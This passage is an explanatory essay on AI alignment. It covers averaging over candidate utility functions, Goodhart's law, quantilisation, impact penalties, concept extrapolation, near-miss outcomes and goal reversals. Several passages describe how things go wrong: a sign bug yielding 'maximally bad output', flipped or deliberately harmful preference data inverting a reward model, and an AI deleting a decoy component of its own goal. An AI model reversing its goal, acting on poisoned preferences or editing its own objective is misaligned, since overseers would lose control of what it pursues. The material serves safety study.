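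Even if the true function is a candidate, the AI may still choose a bad plan because it gives that function too little probability. Demski says that, on a first analysis, the true function needs more than 50% to be guaranteed any influence on the choice. Suppose it has 45%, and every other candidate favours a plan that the true function ranks last. If the stakes are equally high under every candidate, the AI chooses that plan.

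Armstrong replied that this is only correct if the true utility rises roughly in line with resources. If people lose a great deal when something vital disappears, the AI has a strong reason to preserve it. The arithmetic of the companion world supports this, since a candidate with a probability of 3% can outweigh one with 97% if the loss under it is large enough. But his reply requires a common scale that preserves the size of the loss.

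Armstrong addressed realizability by saying that his approach defines the desired utility by a constructive process, so the correct preferences are among the candidates by definition. This requires a set of candidates large enough for the designers to be confident they have missed nothing. Demski answered that a real AI may have to do without such a large set. He preferred methods that work even if the correct preferences are not among the candidates, though he said he might not have fully understood Armstrong's point about construction.

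Demski also made a point that supports Armstrong's case: the plausible candidates all have to explain the same evidence about people, so they should agree about a great deal, and it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing the true one. For avoiding catastrophe, this agreement matters more than whether the exact U_H is on the list. Suppose no candidate is exactly right, but several give the companion world about −150. The AI will reject that world if their combined probability is above roughly 3.2%. It needs enough candidates that rate the disaster as U_H does, even if they disagree about everything else.

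That agreement is most likely for disasters that the evidence covers, such as forced isolation. Nearly all the candidates could still be wrong about simulated companions in the same way. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes a related objection. The actions that score highest on the proxy are usually far from the situations where designers have data, so the AI has to rely on its prior assumptions about how trustworthy the proxy is. Good priors are hard to specify, and computing the right probabilities may take too long. The group thinks averaging would be the best an AI could do if it had an ideal set of beliefs.

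### Knowing only that proxies fail

Armstrong also tried to show that even a little knowledge could help. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), he writes the true utility as the proxy plus an unknown error. If the AI thinks that any error and its exact opposite are equally likely, the errors average to zero and the AI maximises the proxy as if it were perfect.

For example, suppose the proxy gives the companion world a score of 8, and the AI thinks this is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. The true score is then −12 or 28, which still averages 8. But people who worry about Goodhart's law believe that pushing the proxy to its maximum leaves them worse off than some default would. If the default is today's world, with a score of 0, this belief rules out 28, so the AI is left with −12 and rejects the companion world.

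Armstrong's example is a factory that wants nails but measures straight pieces of metal. A powerful AI would turn more and more metal into straight pieces that are useless as nails. Nobody thinks the factory might have made the opposite error and want twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, so the errors aren't symmetrical. He notes that the more powerful the AI, the more informative this knowledge is, because the proxy's maximum gets higher and the error there must be large enough to cancel it.

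A commenter pointed out that the AI might find another plan that exploits the proxy differently. The belief covers only the plan that the proxy ranks first. If a slightly different companion world scores 7.9, and the AI sees no connection between the errors in the two, it will choose that one. Armstrong replied that "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". Other commenters asked how an AI that knew only the proxy could estimate the error at all.

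### Diminishing returns and the smooth minimum

Diminishing returns discourage the AI from sacrificing everything to one value. Armstrong adds them to his robot by making each further turn in a square worth slightly less. After n turns there, the next one is worth 1/(ln n + 1), which is 1 after the first turn and about 0.13 after a thousand. As long as the robot values earlier rewards a little more than later ones, it now returns to both squares infinitely often, whatever nonzero probabilities it gives the two functions.

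The result also depends on the available options. Suppose the robot can reach a square worth 0.7 per turn under the "left" function and 0.5 under the "right" one. It goes there, because the average of 0.6 beats the 0.501 it would get on the left. But if a square is worth 1.5 under the more likely function and −0.1 under the less likely one, the robot chooses it, and the outcome is worse under the less likely function than if the robot had done nothing. Armstrong expects this to happen more often when the candidate functions are opposed, as when one assigns value to happy people and another only to preventing suffering.

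A smooth minimum protects every value on the list more strongly. One version, for n scores x₁ to xₙ, is

−(1/k) × ln[(e^(−kx₁) + … + e^(−kxₙ)) / n]

When k is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest score. Suppose Ruth has preferences about pain, conversation and meeting other people. Kinder contact scores 6 on all three, and the companion world scores 10, 10 and 0. The ordinary average favours the companion world by 6.7 to 6. With k = 0.1 the companion world falls to 5.5, and with k = 1 it falls to 1.1. Kinder contact stays at 6 for every k because its scores are equal.

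Armstrong thinks the best utility function looks like a smooth minimum of some of the features in the world. An AI that doesn't know which features those are should then use a smooth minimum of all of them, with different weights. This would let designers include many doubtful preferences without knowing which are real. But a preference Ruth doesn't have can block something good. If the AI gives equal weight to a fourth preference on which kinder contact scores 0, then with k = 1 the overall score of kinder contact drops from 6 to 1.4. And if "meeting other people" isn't on the list, no value of k will make the AI reject the companion world.

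### Planning for the worst candidate

Designers could have the AI score each plan by the lowest value that any candidate utility function gives it. The companion world would then score −200 even if p were one in a billion, and the AI would choose kinder contact.

Armstrong argues against this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He sorts the world's variables into ones that people can trade off against each other, ones that might be necessary for anything to have value, and ones that become disastrous if they fall too low. Suppose 20 variables might be necessary and five of them are, but the AI can't tell which. An AI that averages over the possibilities would expect to lose a quarter of the tradeable value if it let one of the 20 fail, so it would accept that risk only if doing so raised the tradeable value by more than a third. An AI that planned for the worst would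 refuse however large the gain, even if only one variable in a trillion trillion were necessary.

It can also behave terribly once a possibly necessary variable has failed. The worst case is then already as bad as that failure can make it, so the AI would give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring that variable.

Armstrong argues more broadly that any good reason for caution can go into the average. If someone fears that averaging will cause a particular problem, they can estimate how bad it is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then change the utility function accordingly. He concedes that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, so a cruder rule could be safer in practice. That concession matters at p = 1%, where averaging chooses the companion world. This choice is correct by the designers' own standards if they trust the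 1%, but if they suspect that they have underestimated p and don't know by how much, planning for the worst protects them from that error.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes a pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor. A simplified agent of this kind, choosing for Ruth, could rank its candidates from most to least probable and add them to a set in that order until their total probability reaches, say, 99.5%. It would then judge each plan by the worst score from any candidate in the set, and let the mentor decide if no plan scored well enough.

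This agent would reject the companion world when p is 1%, because the other candidate has only 99%, which is below the 99.5% threshold, so the set must include both. At 0.4% the objecting candidate would drop out, and the agent would choose the companion world. Raising the threshold makes the agent safer but leaves it fewer plans that every candidate in the set accepts, so it has to call on the mentor more often. Most of what it does might also be what the mentor would have done anyway. The mentor has to be reliable in the unfamiliar cases that the agent hands over, but one who had lived happily with a companion for years might choose the companion world without hesitation.

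### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard the AI optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with an AI told to win money on the stock market, which might accidentally crash the market because its goal doesn't mention crashes. A quantiliser works in four steps:

1. The designers choose a baseline, such as the range of plans that a careful person might propose, with a probability for each.
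2. The AI ranks these plans by proxy score.
3. It keeps the top fraction q, measured by baseline probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

If q is 1%, the AI chooses from the best hundredth of what the careful person might have done. No plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the baseline. In general, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, which gives the guarantee

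expected cost ≤ (1/q) × the baseline's expected cost

This holds for any cost that can't be negative, including costs nobody has thought to measure, and however wrong the proxy is. It doesn't require probabilities over utility functions. *When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor also proved that quantilising achieves the highest proxy score of any method that limits how much more likely a plan can become.

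Suppose one in a million of the careful person's plans would be catastrophic. With q at 1%, the AI's risk is at most one in 10,000 for each choice. If it makes a thousand such choices, the total risk could approach 10%. With q at one in a million, the upper bound on the risk of a single choice rises to 100%, so it no longer rules out certain catastrophe. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% of plans score on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Setting q at 1% therefore gives a worthwhile improvement on a person's ordinary plans, but far less than a powerful AI could find by searching freely.

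One critic called quantilisers a failure for this reason. He argued that they do roughly as well as a perfect maximiser limited to plans of at most log₂(1/q) yes-or-no choices, or about 20 when q is one in a million. But Armstrong proposed searching less as a remedy for worlds that only look good, and the 25 decisions he suggested correspond to a q of about one in 33 million. He and the critic describe the same limit but disagree about whether such a weak optimiser is worth having.

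The guarantee also limits only harm, and a plan's unmeasured effects may be good as well. Suppose half the baseline plans do 100 points of unmeasured good and half do 100 points of unmeasured harm, so the average effect is zero. A quantiliser with q at 50% could pick only from the harmful half. Its expected harm would then be 100, which is within the bound of twice the baseline's 50, but people would lose the good that used to balance the harm. Setting q to 100% avoids this because the AI then imitates the baseline.

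The baseline matters as much as q. No careful person would propose ending human contact, so a quantiliser whose baseline is a careful person's suggestions would be very unlikely to propose it in one step. But a careful person might well suggest a companion to someone lonely. If the proxy overrates evenings with companions, the quantiliser will recommend them more and more often, and each recommendation will be one a careful person might make.

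Demski likes that quantilisation lets designers safely allow more optimisation as they become more certain of the utility function, though he doesn't present it as a full solution. He also thinks choosing at random helps against adversaries, because they can't be sure which plan to corrupt.

### Penalties for side effects

Another way to limit the damage is to penalise the AI for changing the world. Suppose it maximises V_H minus λ times the amount of change, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Today's world scores 0 and involves no change. Kinder contact scores 3 and changes things by 2 units, while the companion world scores 8 and changes them by 20. The AI chooses kinder contact over the companion world if λ is above about 0.28. If λ is above 1.5, it does nothing.

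The designers therefore don't need to know the exact value of λ or to have thought of the companion world, but they do need a measure that counts the end of friendship as a larger change than a new bus timetable. Counting the atoms that move would not do this. Armstrong suggests in his agenda that methods for keeping an AI's impact low seem to require at least a simplified version of U_H, because only human preferences determine which changes matter. The penalty can then inherit V_H's errors. If V_H assigns the same value to a companion as to a friend, the measure may count replacing friends with companions as hardly any change.

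Designers must also decide what to compare the world with. If they compare each year with the year before and penalise the square of the change, a change of 20 units in one year incurs a penalty of 400, but the same change spread evenly over twenty years incurs a total of only 20. A slow drift into the companion world would therefore incur little penalty. Comparing each year with today's world avoids this, but penalises the AI for curing a disease as well as for ending friendships.

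### Extending concepts to new situations

Armstrong has also looked for ways to make an AI more uncertain where it should be. In one of his examples, a robot crosses a room to reach a flag. If its designers penalise it only for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases. He would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things it shouldn't crush. From other examples, it might learn that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as the baby, and so choose a route that hits fewer objects.

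The robot can also learn that its designers are overconfident. Suppose they first tell it that one object in twelve matters. After it breaks too many, they say one in nine, and then, knowing that they tend to underestimate, one in six. The true figure is one in three. The robot notices that every correction has been too small, so it raises its estimate to one in three on its own and takes a longer, safer route.

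A commenter objected that such an AI might stay uncertain forever and spend enormous resources protecting things that nobody values. People would then need a way to switch it off, and their safety would depend mostly on that switch. Armstrong accepted that the uncertainty would never fully disappear. He thought the waste could be worth it if the alternative was probably a disaster, especially since he believes that extra resources matter less the more people already have.

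Armstrong supplies the types of object and the true rates in these examples himself. The examples show how an AI with the right kind of uncertainty would behave, but not how it would become uncertain about something its designers had never listed. In his 2021 post, he accepts that Goodhart problems will always remain if key variables are missing. He says this is why he turned to model splintering, the study of what happens when an AI's way of describing the world breaks down. The aim is for the AI to add variables as it becomes more powerful and better informed. He later used the term "concept extrapolation" for the task of carrying old concepts into the new description.

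In Ruth's case, the AI's records contain one variable, company, because everyone she has talked to was human. Companions split this into two variables, conversation and contact with people. The AI would have to notice the split, construct a version of her preferences for each way of extending the old concept, and then ask her or choose a plan that does well on all of them. Averaging can't do the first step, because it only redistributes probability among existing candidates. Armstrong has said he doesn't think any Bayesian framework describes the task well when an AI draws boundaries that people never had in mind.

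Concept extrapolation could therefore supply the candidate that averaging lacks. If noticing the split raised p from zero to 5%, the AI would reject the companion world without having to know which continuation was right. But the AI could miss the split, just as KataGo missed the effect of the superko rule.

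## Forgone value and near misses

Suppose an AI uses these methods well enough never to choose the companion world. It could still leave Ruth with a future that is pleasant but much worse than the best one within its reach. Some people would say that the AI had avoided catastrophe and others that it had caused one, because they would hold the future to different standards:

- It is better than what an AI with a random goal would have produced.
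- It is acceptable to the people whose preferences the AI serves.
- It is close to the best the AI could have achieved.

A powerful AI with a random goal would almost certainly leave a world without people, so the lowest standard looks easy to meet. The highest standard is very strict. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) quote Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers extinction and anything else that would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential. By that definition, a comfortable future that could never achieve more than a tenth of what was possible might count as a catastrophe.

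Armstrong aims for the two lower standards. He calls an outcome adequate if it avoids disaster and is clearly better than the result of maximising a random utility function.

### A mixture of preferences and pleasure

In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, Armstrong illustrates this with an AI that maximises

U(q) = qU_p + (1 − q)U_h

Here U_p measures how fully people get what they prefer, U_h measures their pleasure, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. (The small h stands for hedonism, so U_h is not the ideal function U_H.)

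When q is 5%, people are generally happy, and the AI follows their other preferences as long as this doesn't make them unhappy. When q is 95%, people get whatever they prefer unless it would cause them huge misery. Over the whole future of the universe, these weights would lead to very different worlds. But Armstrong thinks none of the worlds in this range is that bad, and that few people would risk the survival of the universe to change q within that range.

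The ends of the range are riskier. If q is 0, people are happy but their choices are ignored, and if q is 1, they might get everything they prefer and still be miserable. Their preference for pleasure gives some protection against this, but Armstrong notes that people with some forms of depression are miserable yet unwilling to choose otherwise. He sets aside cases where pleasure and preferences don't conflict. A pill that made people happy without affecting anything else they wanted would remove the conflict.

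The width of the safe range depends on how sharply the two goods conflict. In an invented example, let preference satisfaction p and pleasure h each run from 0 to 1. Under a harsh trade-off, the AI can reach any combination where p² + h² ≤ 1. Under a mild one, the limit is p¹⁰ + h¹⁰ ≤ 1, which allows both to be high at once.

| Weight on preferences (q) | Harsh: preferences | Harsh: pleasure | Mild: preferences | Mild: pleasure |
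|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Under the mild trade-off, people still get most of what they want when the weight is only 1%, but under the harsh one, a weight of 5% is nearly as bad as zero.

A commenter on the post asked why a weight of 5% isn't close enough to 0 to be a disaster. The commenter argued that if U_p is the correct utility function and lowering q from 100% to 5% halves its value, this is equivalent to a 50% risk of losing everything. This follows from what utilities mean, since getting half the value for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between all of it and none. In the table, the same reduction in q is equivalent to a 28% risk of losing everything under the mild trade-off and a 95% risk under the harsh one.

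Armstrong replied that q has no true value. People care about both things, but their preferences don't determine the exact mixture, and they can judge a weight only by other preferences that are equally underdefined. Losing something they value also seems to bother people much more than a gain pleases them. He therefore thinks a mixture, or a smooth minimum, represents them better than any single preference. Accepting a formal system in which one extreme is correct would mean rejecting the preferences people have today, and he saw no reason to do that. He admitted that his argument gets "wishywashy" about weights very close to the extremes.

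This is a good answer to the assumption that U_p alone is correct, but the commenter's challenge doesn't need that assumption. Armstrong's procedure would produce a U_H with definite weights. If U_H gave preferences a weight of 60% and the AI used 5%, the AI would lose about 40% of the attainable value under the harsh trade-off and 11% under the mild one, as measured by U_H. Armstrong could say that an equally good procedure might have given a different weight, which makes the exact loss less meaningful. But this reply applies only to weights that some reasonable procedure would produce. If every reasonable procedure gave preferences a weight between 40% and 70%, an AI that used 5% would be making a real mistake.

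### Why good futures might still fall far short

Armstrong's remark that few people would risk the universe to adjust q is also a claim about value. If people would refuse even a small risk of extinction to move from one world to another, they must think the second is only slightly better. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that people are wrong to judge good futures this way. Forethought is a research group that studies how the long-term future might go.

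They measure value by gambles, as the commenter did. Extinction has a value of 0, and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. They call a future near-best if its value is above 0.9 and mostly great if it is above 0.5. A future is therefore mostly great if having it for certain is better than a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

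Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the argument, they admit that their intuitions strongly favour this utopia over a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

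A single flaw could remove most of a future's value without anyone noticing. Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Future people might own digital minds that deserve rights, or give digital minds the vote and lose control of society to a population that grows much faster than their own. They might fill the universe with blissful beings that have no friendships or autonomy, or avoid doing so when bliss was all that mattered. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would approve of, and they don't say which of these choices would be right.

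They suggest treating value as a product of several factors. Suppose a future scores 0.9 on each of four things that matter to Ruth and 0.1 on company. The average is 0.74, but the product is only 0.07. In their example, five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The product averages about 0.03, and a future that is better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, compared with about 0.48 for one in the top thousandth.

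U_H is mainly a weighted sum, so losing one value completely removes only that value's share of the total. If value is really a product, Yudkowsky's claim that omitting one value could ruin the future is correct, and a sum is the wrong form for U_H. But the example exaggerates the difficulty if the factors tend to rise together. A society that was very careful about the rights of digital minds would probably also be careful about other moral questions, which would make high scores on every factor more common.

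### Bounded and unbounded value

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that few of the futures we might reach count as mostly great. They compare views by how value grows with the resources people use.

On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good a future can be. The most plausible unbounded views are roughly linear, so twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Using every galaxy wouldn't by itself make a future mostly great, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than typical good ones. Most resources would also have to go to something very specific.

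A bounded view, on which value approaches a ceiling, can be easygoing only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. The view is then linear in practice, because any curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

Even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose the value of x star systems' worth of good is x/(1 + x), so that one star system's worth achieves half the maximum, and that bad things are measured the same way. Now suppose people settle all 10²² star systems within reach, and one of them is terrible. If the view values good and bad separately and then subtracts, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad subtracts 0.5. The total is just under 0.5, so one terrible star system leaves the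 future just short of mostly great. If the view subtracts the amount of bad from the amount of good before applying the formula, the terrible star system makes almost no difference.

Only this last kind of view is clearly easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has serious problems. Suppose that, on this view, one bad thing balances one good thing. A future with a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness is then no better than extinction, but adding a single star system of common-sense utopia makes that future mostly great.

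When someone is unsure which view is right, the value they assign to a future depends on how they compare the views. In one example, someone divides their confidence equally between three views, which value the common-sense utopia at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001. The average is 0.53, so the utopia barely counts as mostly great. But this assumes that all three views attach the same importance to the difference between extinction and a best feasible future. An AI that averages over candidates for U_H must also put them on a common scale, and here too the choice of scale can reverse the answer. On one scale, a plan with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia is far worse than extinction, while on another it is much better than a plan with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and small chances of eutopia and extinction.

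If good futures usually fall far short of the best feasible one, then avoiding disaster secures only a small part of what is possible. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives illustrative figures close to his own views: humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving future achieves 10% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% of 90%). But he doubts that improving good futures is as tractable as preventing disasters, and calls this the strongest argument against his position.

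### What a small fraction means

Moorhouse himself gave one of the best defences of Armstrong's position in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He said that expressing a future's value as a fraction of the best future's can make it sound barren when it isn't. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best might still be far better than today's world, and its joy and freedom would be real.

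Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view of value, a civilisation filling the smaller universe would once have seemed near-best, but would now seem to achieve less than a billionth of what was possible, even though nobody's life in it would be any worse. The shortfall is value that people failed to create, and it is reasonable to care much less about that than about extinction or misery.

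Another reader of the series suggested that society should concentrate on improving its present course, because it will probably miss the narrow target. Moorhouse hoped that the two approaches would lead to similar actions because both, for example, give people reason to prevent extreme concentrations of power. He also accepted that pursuing a small chance of the best future could have the highest expected value and still be the wrong choice.

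Armstrong can also reply that U_H represents what a person prefers, whether or not those preferences are morally correct. Suppose Ruth would refuse any serious risk of extinction to improve on the common-sense utopia. A faithful U_H should then score that utopia near the maximum, unless she has a strong meta-preference to the contrary, such as a wish to count every possible life equally. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument therefore doesn't show that V_H would do badly by the standard of U_H.

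*The moral blind spot in AI governance* gives a reason to doubt that standard. It warns that aligning powerful AI with society's current values could amplify the flaws in those values and lock them in. If Ruth and nearly everyone else are wrong to disregard digital minds, an AI could satisfy U_H perfectly and still leave those minds in misery.

### Almost correct goals

A near miss is an outcome that is worse than an unrelated goal would have produced, because the AI's goal is almost right. Such an outcome fails even the lowest of the three standards, although the designers came close to meeting the highest.

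The standard example of an unrelated goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. An AI with this goal would kill everyone, but it would not aim to create minds. An AI with an almost correct goal would aim to create minds and could be wrong about what was good for them. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, describes an AI whose goal specifies human-like beings and the conditions they should live in. A programming mistake or an unforeseen loophole makes those conditions bad for them, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with these miserable beings.

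Brian Tomasik gives a similar example in Reducing Suffering's *Near miss*. People ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates suffer from severe depression or anxiety. He suggests that the risk of near misses first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research, because the AI's goal would have nothing to do with people with no research and would be exactly right with perfect research. Nobody knows whether more research would now raise or lower the risk.

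If V_H starts as a random function and gradually becomes more like U_H, the resulting world may go from empty to miserable before it gets better. This is a problem for any argument that relies on closer approximations being safer.

Armstrong's loneliness example could itself be a near miss, if lifelong isolation is worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated conditions such as being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were mostly predicting how such a life would feel, and people forced to live in isolation might adapt to it better than they expect. But if Ruth's U_H ranked lifelong isolation below death, being killed by a paperclip maximiser would have been better for her.

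People's values also affect which futures they count as near misses. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept such an outcome if it came with even more happiness. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would prefer an empty universe.

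### A goal and its reversal

The most extreme near miss is an AI that has a perfect copy of human values, V, and minimises it. V and −V are as far apart as two reward functions can be by EPIC's measure, but a programmer can turn one into the other by changing a single sign. Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) that being one mistake away from −V is dangerous. He calls an outcome worse than quick extinction a hyperexistential catastrophe, and proposes that designers keep an AI many mistakes away from causing one.

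An AI that contains V violates this principle even if nobody makes a sign error. V specifies the worst possible world as well as the best, so anyone trying to extort the AI could threaten to create the worst one.

Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goal, so that it maximises V + W. Under W, the worst possible event is somebody writing a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper. If an error reverses the whole goal, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But he thinks the AI would delete W as the easiest way to prevent the event, since nobody would have a reason to write the code if W weren't part of its goal. The decoy would also fail if the error reversed V before the designers added W.

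He prefers that an early AI never contain a full description of human values. It could carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from examples, people could give death and every fate worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing its goal would then give it no reason to prefer torture to extinction.

This conflicts directly with Armstrong's agenda, because any information sufficient to identify U_H is also sufficient to identify its minimum. One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they don't, since to value something is to prefer it to something else. Another pointed out that an AI that gave both outcomes the same label would be indifferent between them, and might refuse to let someone in terrible pain die.

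The shared label would also weaken the protection that comes from averaging over candidates, because the information that makes a reversal so terrible is also the AI's main reason to be careful. In the earlier example, the AI rejected the companion world if it gave more than a 2.4% probability to the candidate that scored that world at −200. If the designers raise every negative score to 0 so that the AI can't tell bad outcomes apart, it will reject the companion world only if that probability is above 62.5%.

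### A real sign error

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a small reversal of this kind. The researchers were rewarding a language model for writing text that people would rate highly for positive sentiment, with a KL penalty to keep its writing close to natural language. A code change then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

The researchers note that reversing the sign of the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for the penalty, so it still kept the text natural while the model learned to make it as negative as possible. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

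The additional error made the outcome worse because it kept the model fluent. Tomasik gives a similar example from the 2016 US presidential election. A Hillary Clinton campaign staffer who was asked about a suspicious email mistakenly typed "legitimate" instead of "illegitimate". Hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a meaningless reply would have done no harm.

The OpenAI case shows that an ordinary coding mistake can reverse a learned goal without making the system incompetent. It gives little evidence of how often this would happen in a powerful AI, or whether anyone would notice in time. The goal was also very simple. The reversed model wrote unpleasant text, and had no description of human values that it could have used to work out anything worse.

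Errors in the training data could also reverse a goal. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipped preferences, where the data record the wrong answer as the better one, are ubiquitous in human feedback. Random flips are fairly harmless unless they affect more than half the labels. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time and a fifth of all labels are flipped at random, the data still favour that answer 68% of the time. But Xu and colleagues allow the chance of a flip to depend on the comparison, so the data could be mostly wrong about one kind of question and right about the rest.

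A reversal can also spread from one domain to others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain. This inverted the model's preferences in seven other domains, and more completely than the same data inverted those of the underlying language model. The result shows that training data can cause a reversal without a sign error in the code that a programmer might find. Because the researchers chose harmful data on purpose, it doesn't show that this happens by accident.

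### How likely near misses are

An exact reversal is much easier to prevent than most errors in V_H. Tomasik points out that error-correcting memory would fix bits flipped by cosmic rays, and that independent teams could each specify the goal and compare their versions. Unless a reversed AI was capable enough to hide its goal, its designers would also notice the reversal in its first test, because it would choose whatever they liked least.

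Tomasik explains why even a tiny risk of reversing an AI's goal might matter to someone who cares only about suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that an AI could create. Giving the AI the goal of preventing suffering can then remove at most that millionth, while a reversal would create all of it. The goal therefore does more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal is above about one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no firm view on its conclusion.

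The result differs greatly for someone who also values good lives. If the best future is as good as the worst is bad, aiming for the best is worthwhile as long as success is more likely than a reversal. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count for four to ten times as much as happiness. Even at ten times, aiming for the best is worthwhile if success is more than ten times as likely as a reversal. That seems a modest requirement for a team that checks for sign errors.

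Subtler near misses, such as Gloor's miserable creatures, are harder to rule out because the AI could pass many tests before anyone noticed the mistake. But they would probably involve much less suffering than a reversal, since the suffering would be a side effect. They might be no worse than an unrelated goal. An AI that makes paperclips might run detailed simulations of evolution or use worker programs that can suffer, and it would have no reason to spare them. Tomasik thinks an AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst agony, but he considers it unclear which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall.

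Yudkowsky expects most errors to end in extinction, because very few possible worlds are worse than death. Moorhouse and MacAskill think very few are close to the best either. An AI with a random goal is unlikely to produce either kind of world. An AI that aims at U_H has a much better chance of reaching the best worlds, but it also has more information about what would make a world terrible.

Gloor suggests giving such an AI a backup goal, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety criteria. The backup should be simple and unambitious, so that its failures would be mild. In Ruth's case, it might be to leave people's lives roughly as they are. If V_H ranked universal isolation highest, it would fail a criterion about human contact, and the backup would take over. Ruth would keep her friends, though she would still go to an occasional bad party. People with different values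 would have to agree on the criteria, and Gloor acknowledges that ensuring the backup took over at the right time would be difficult.
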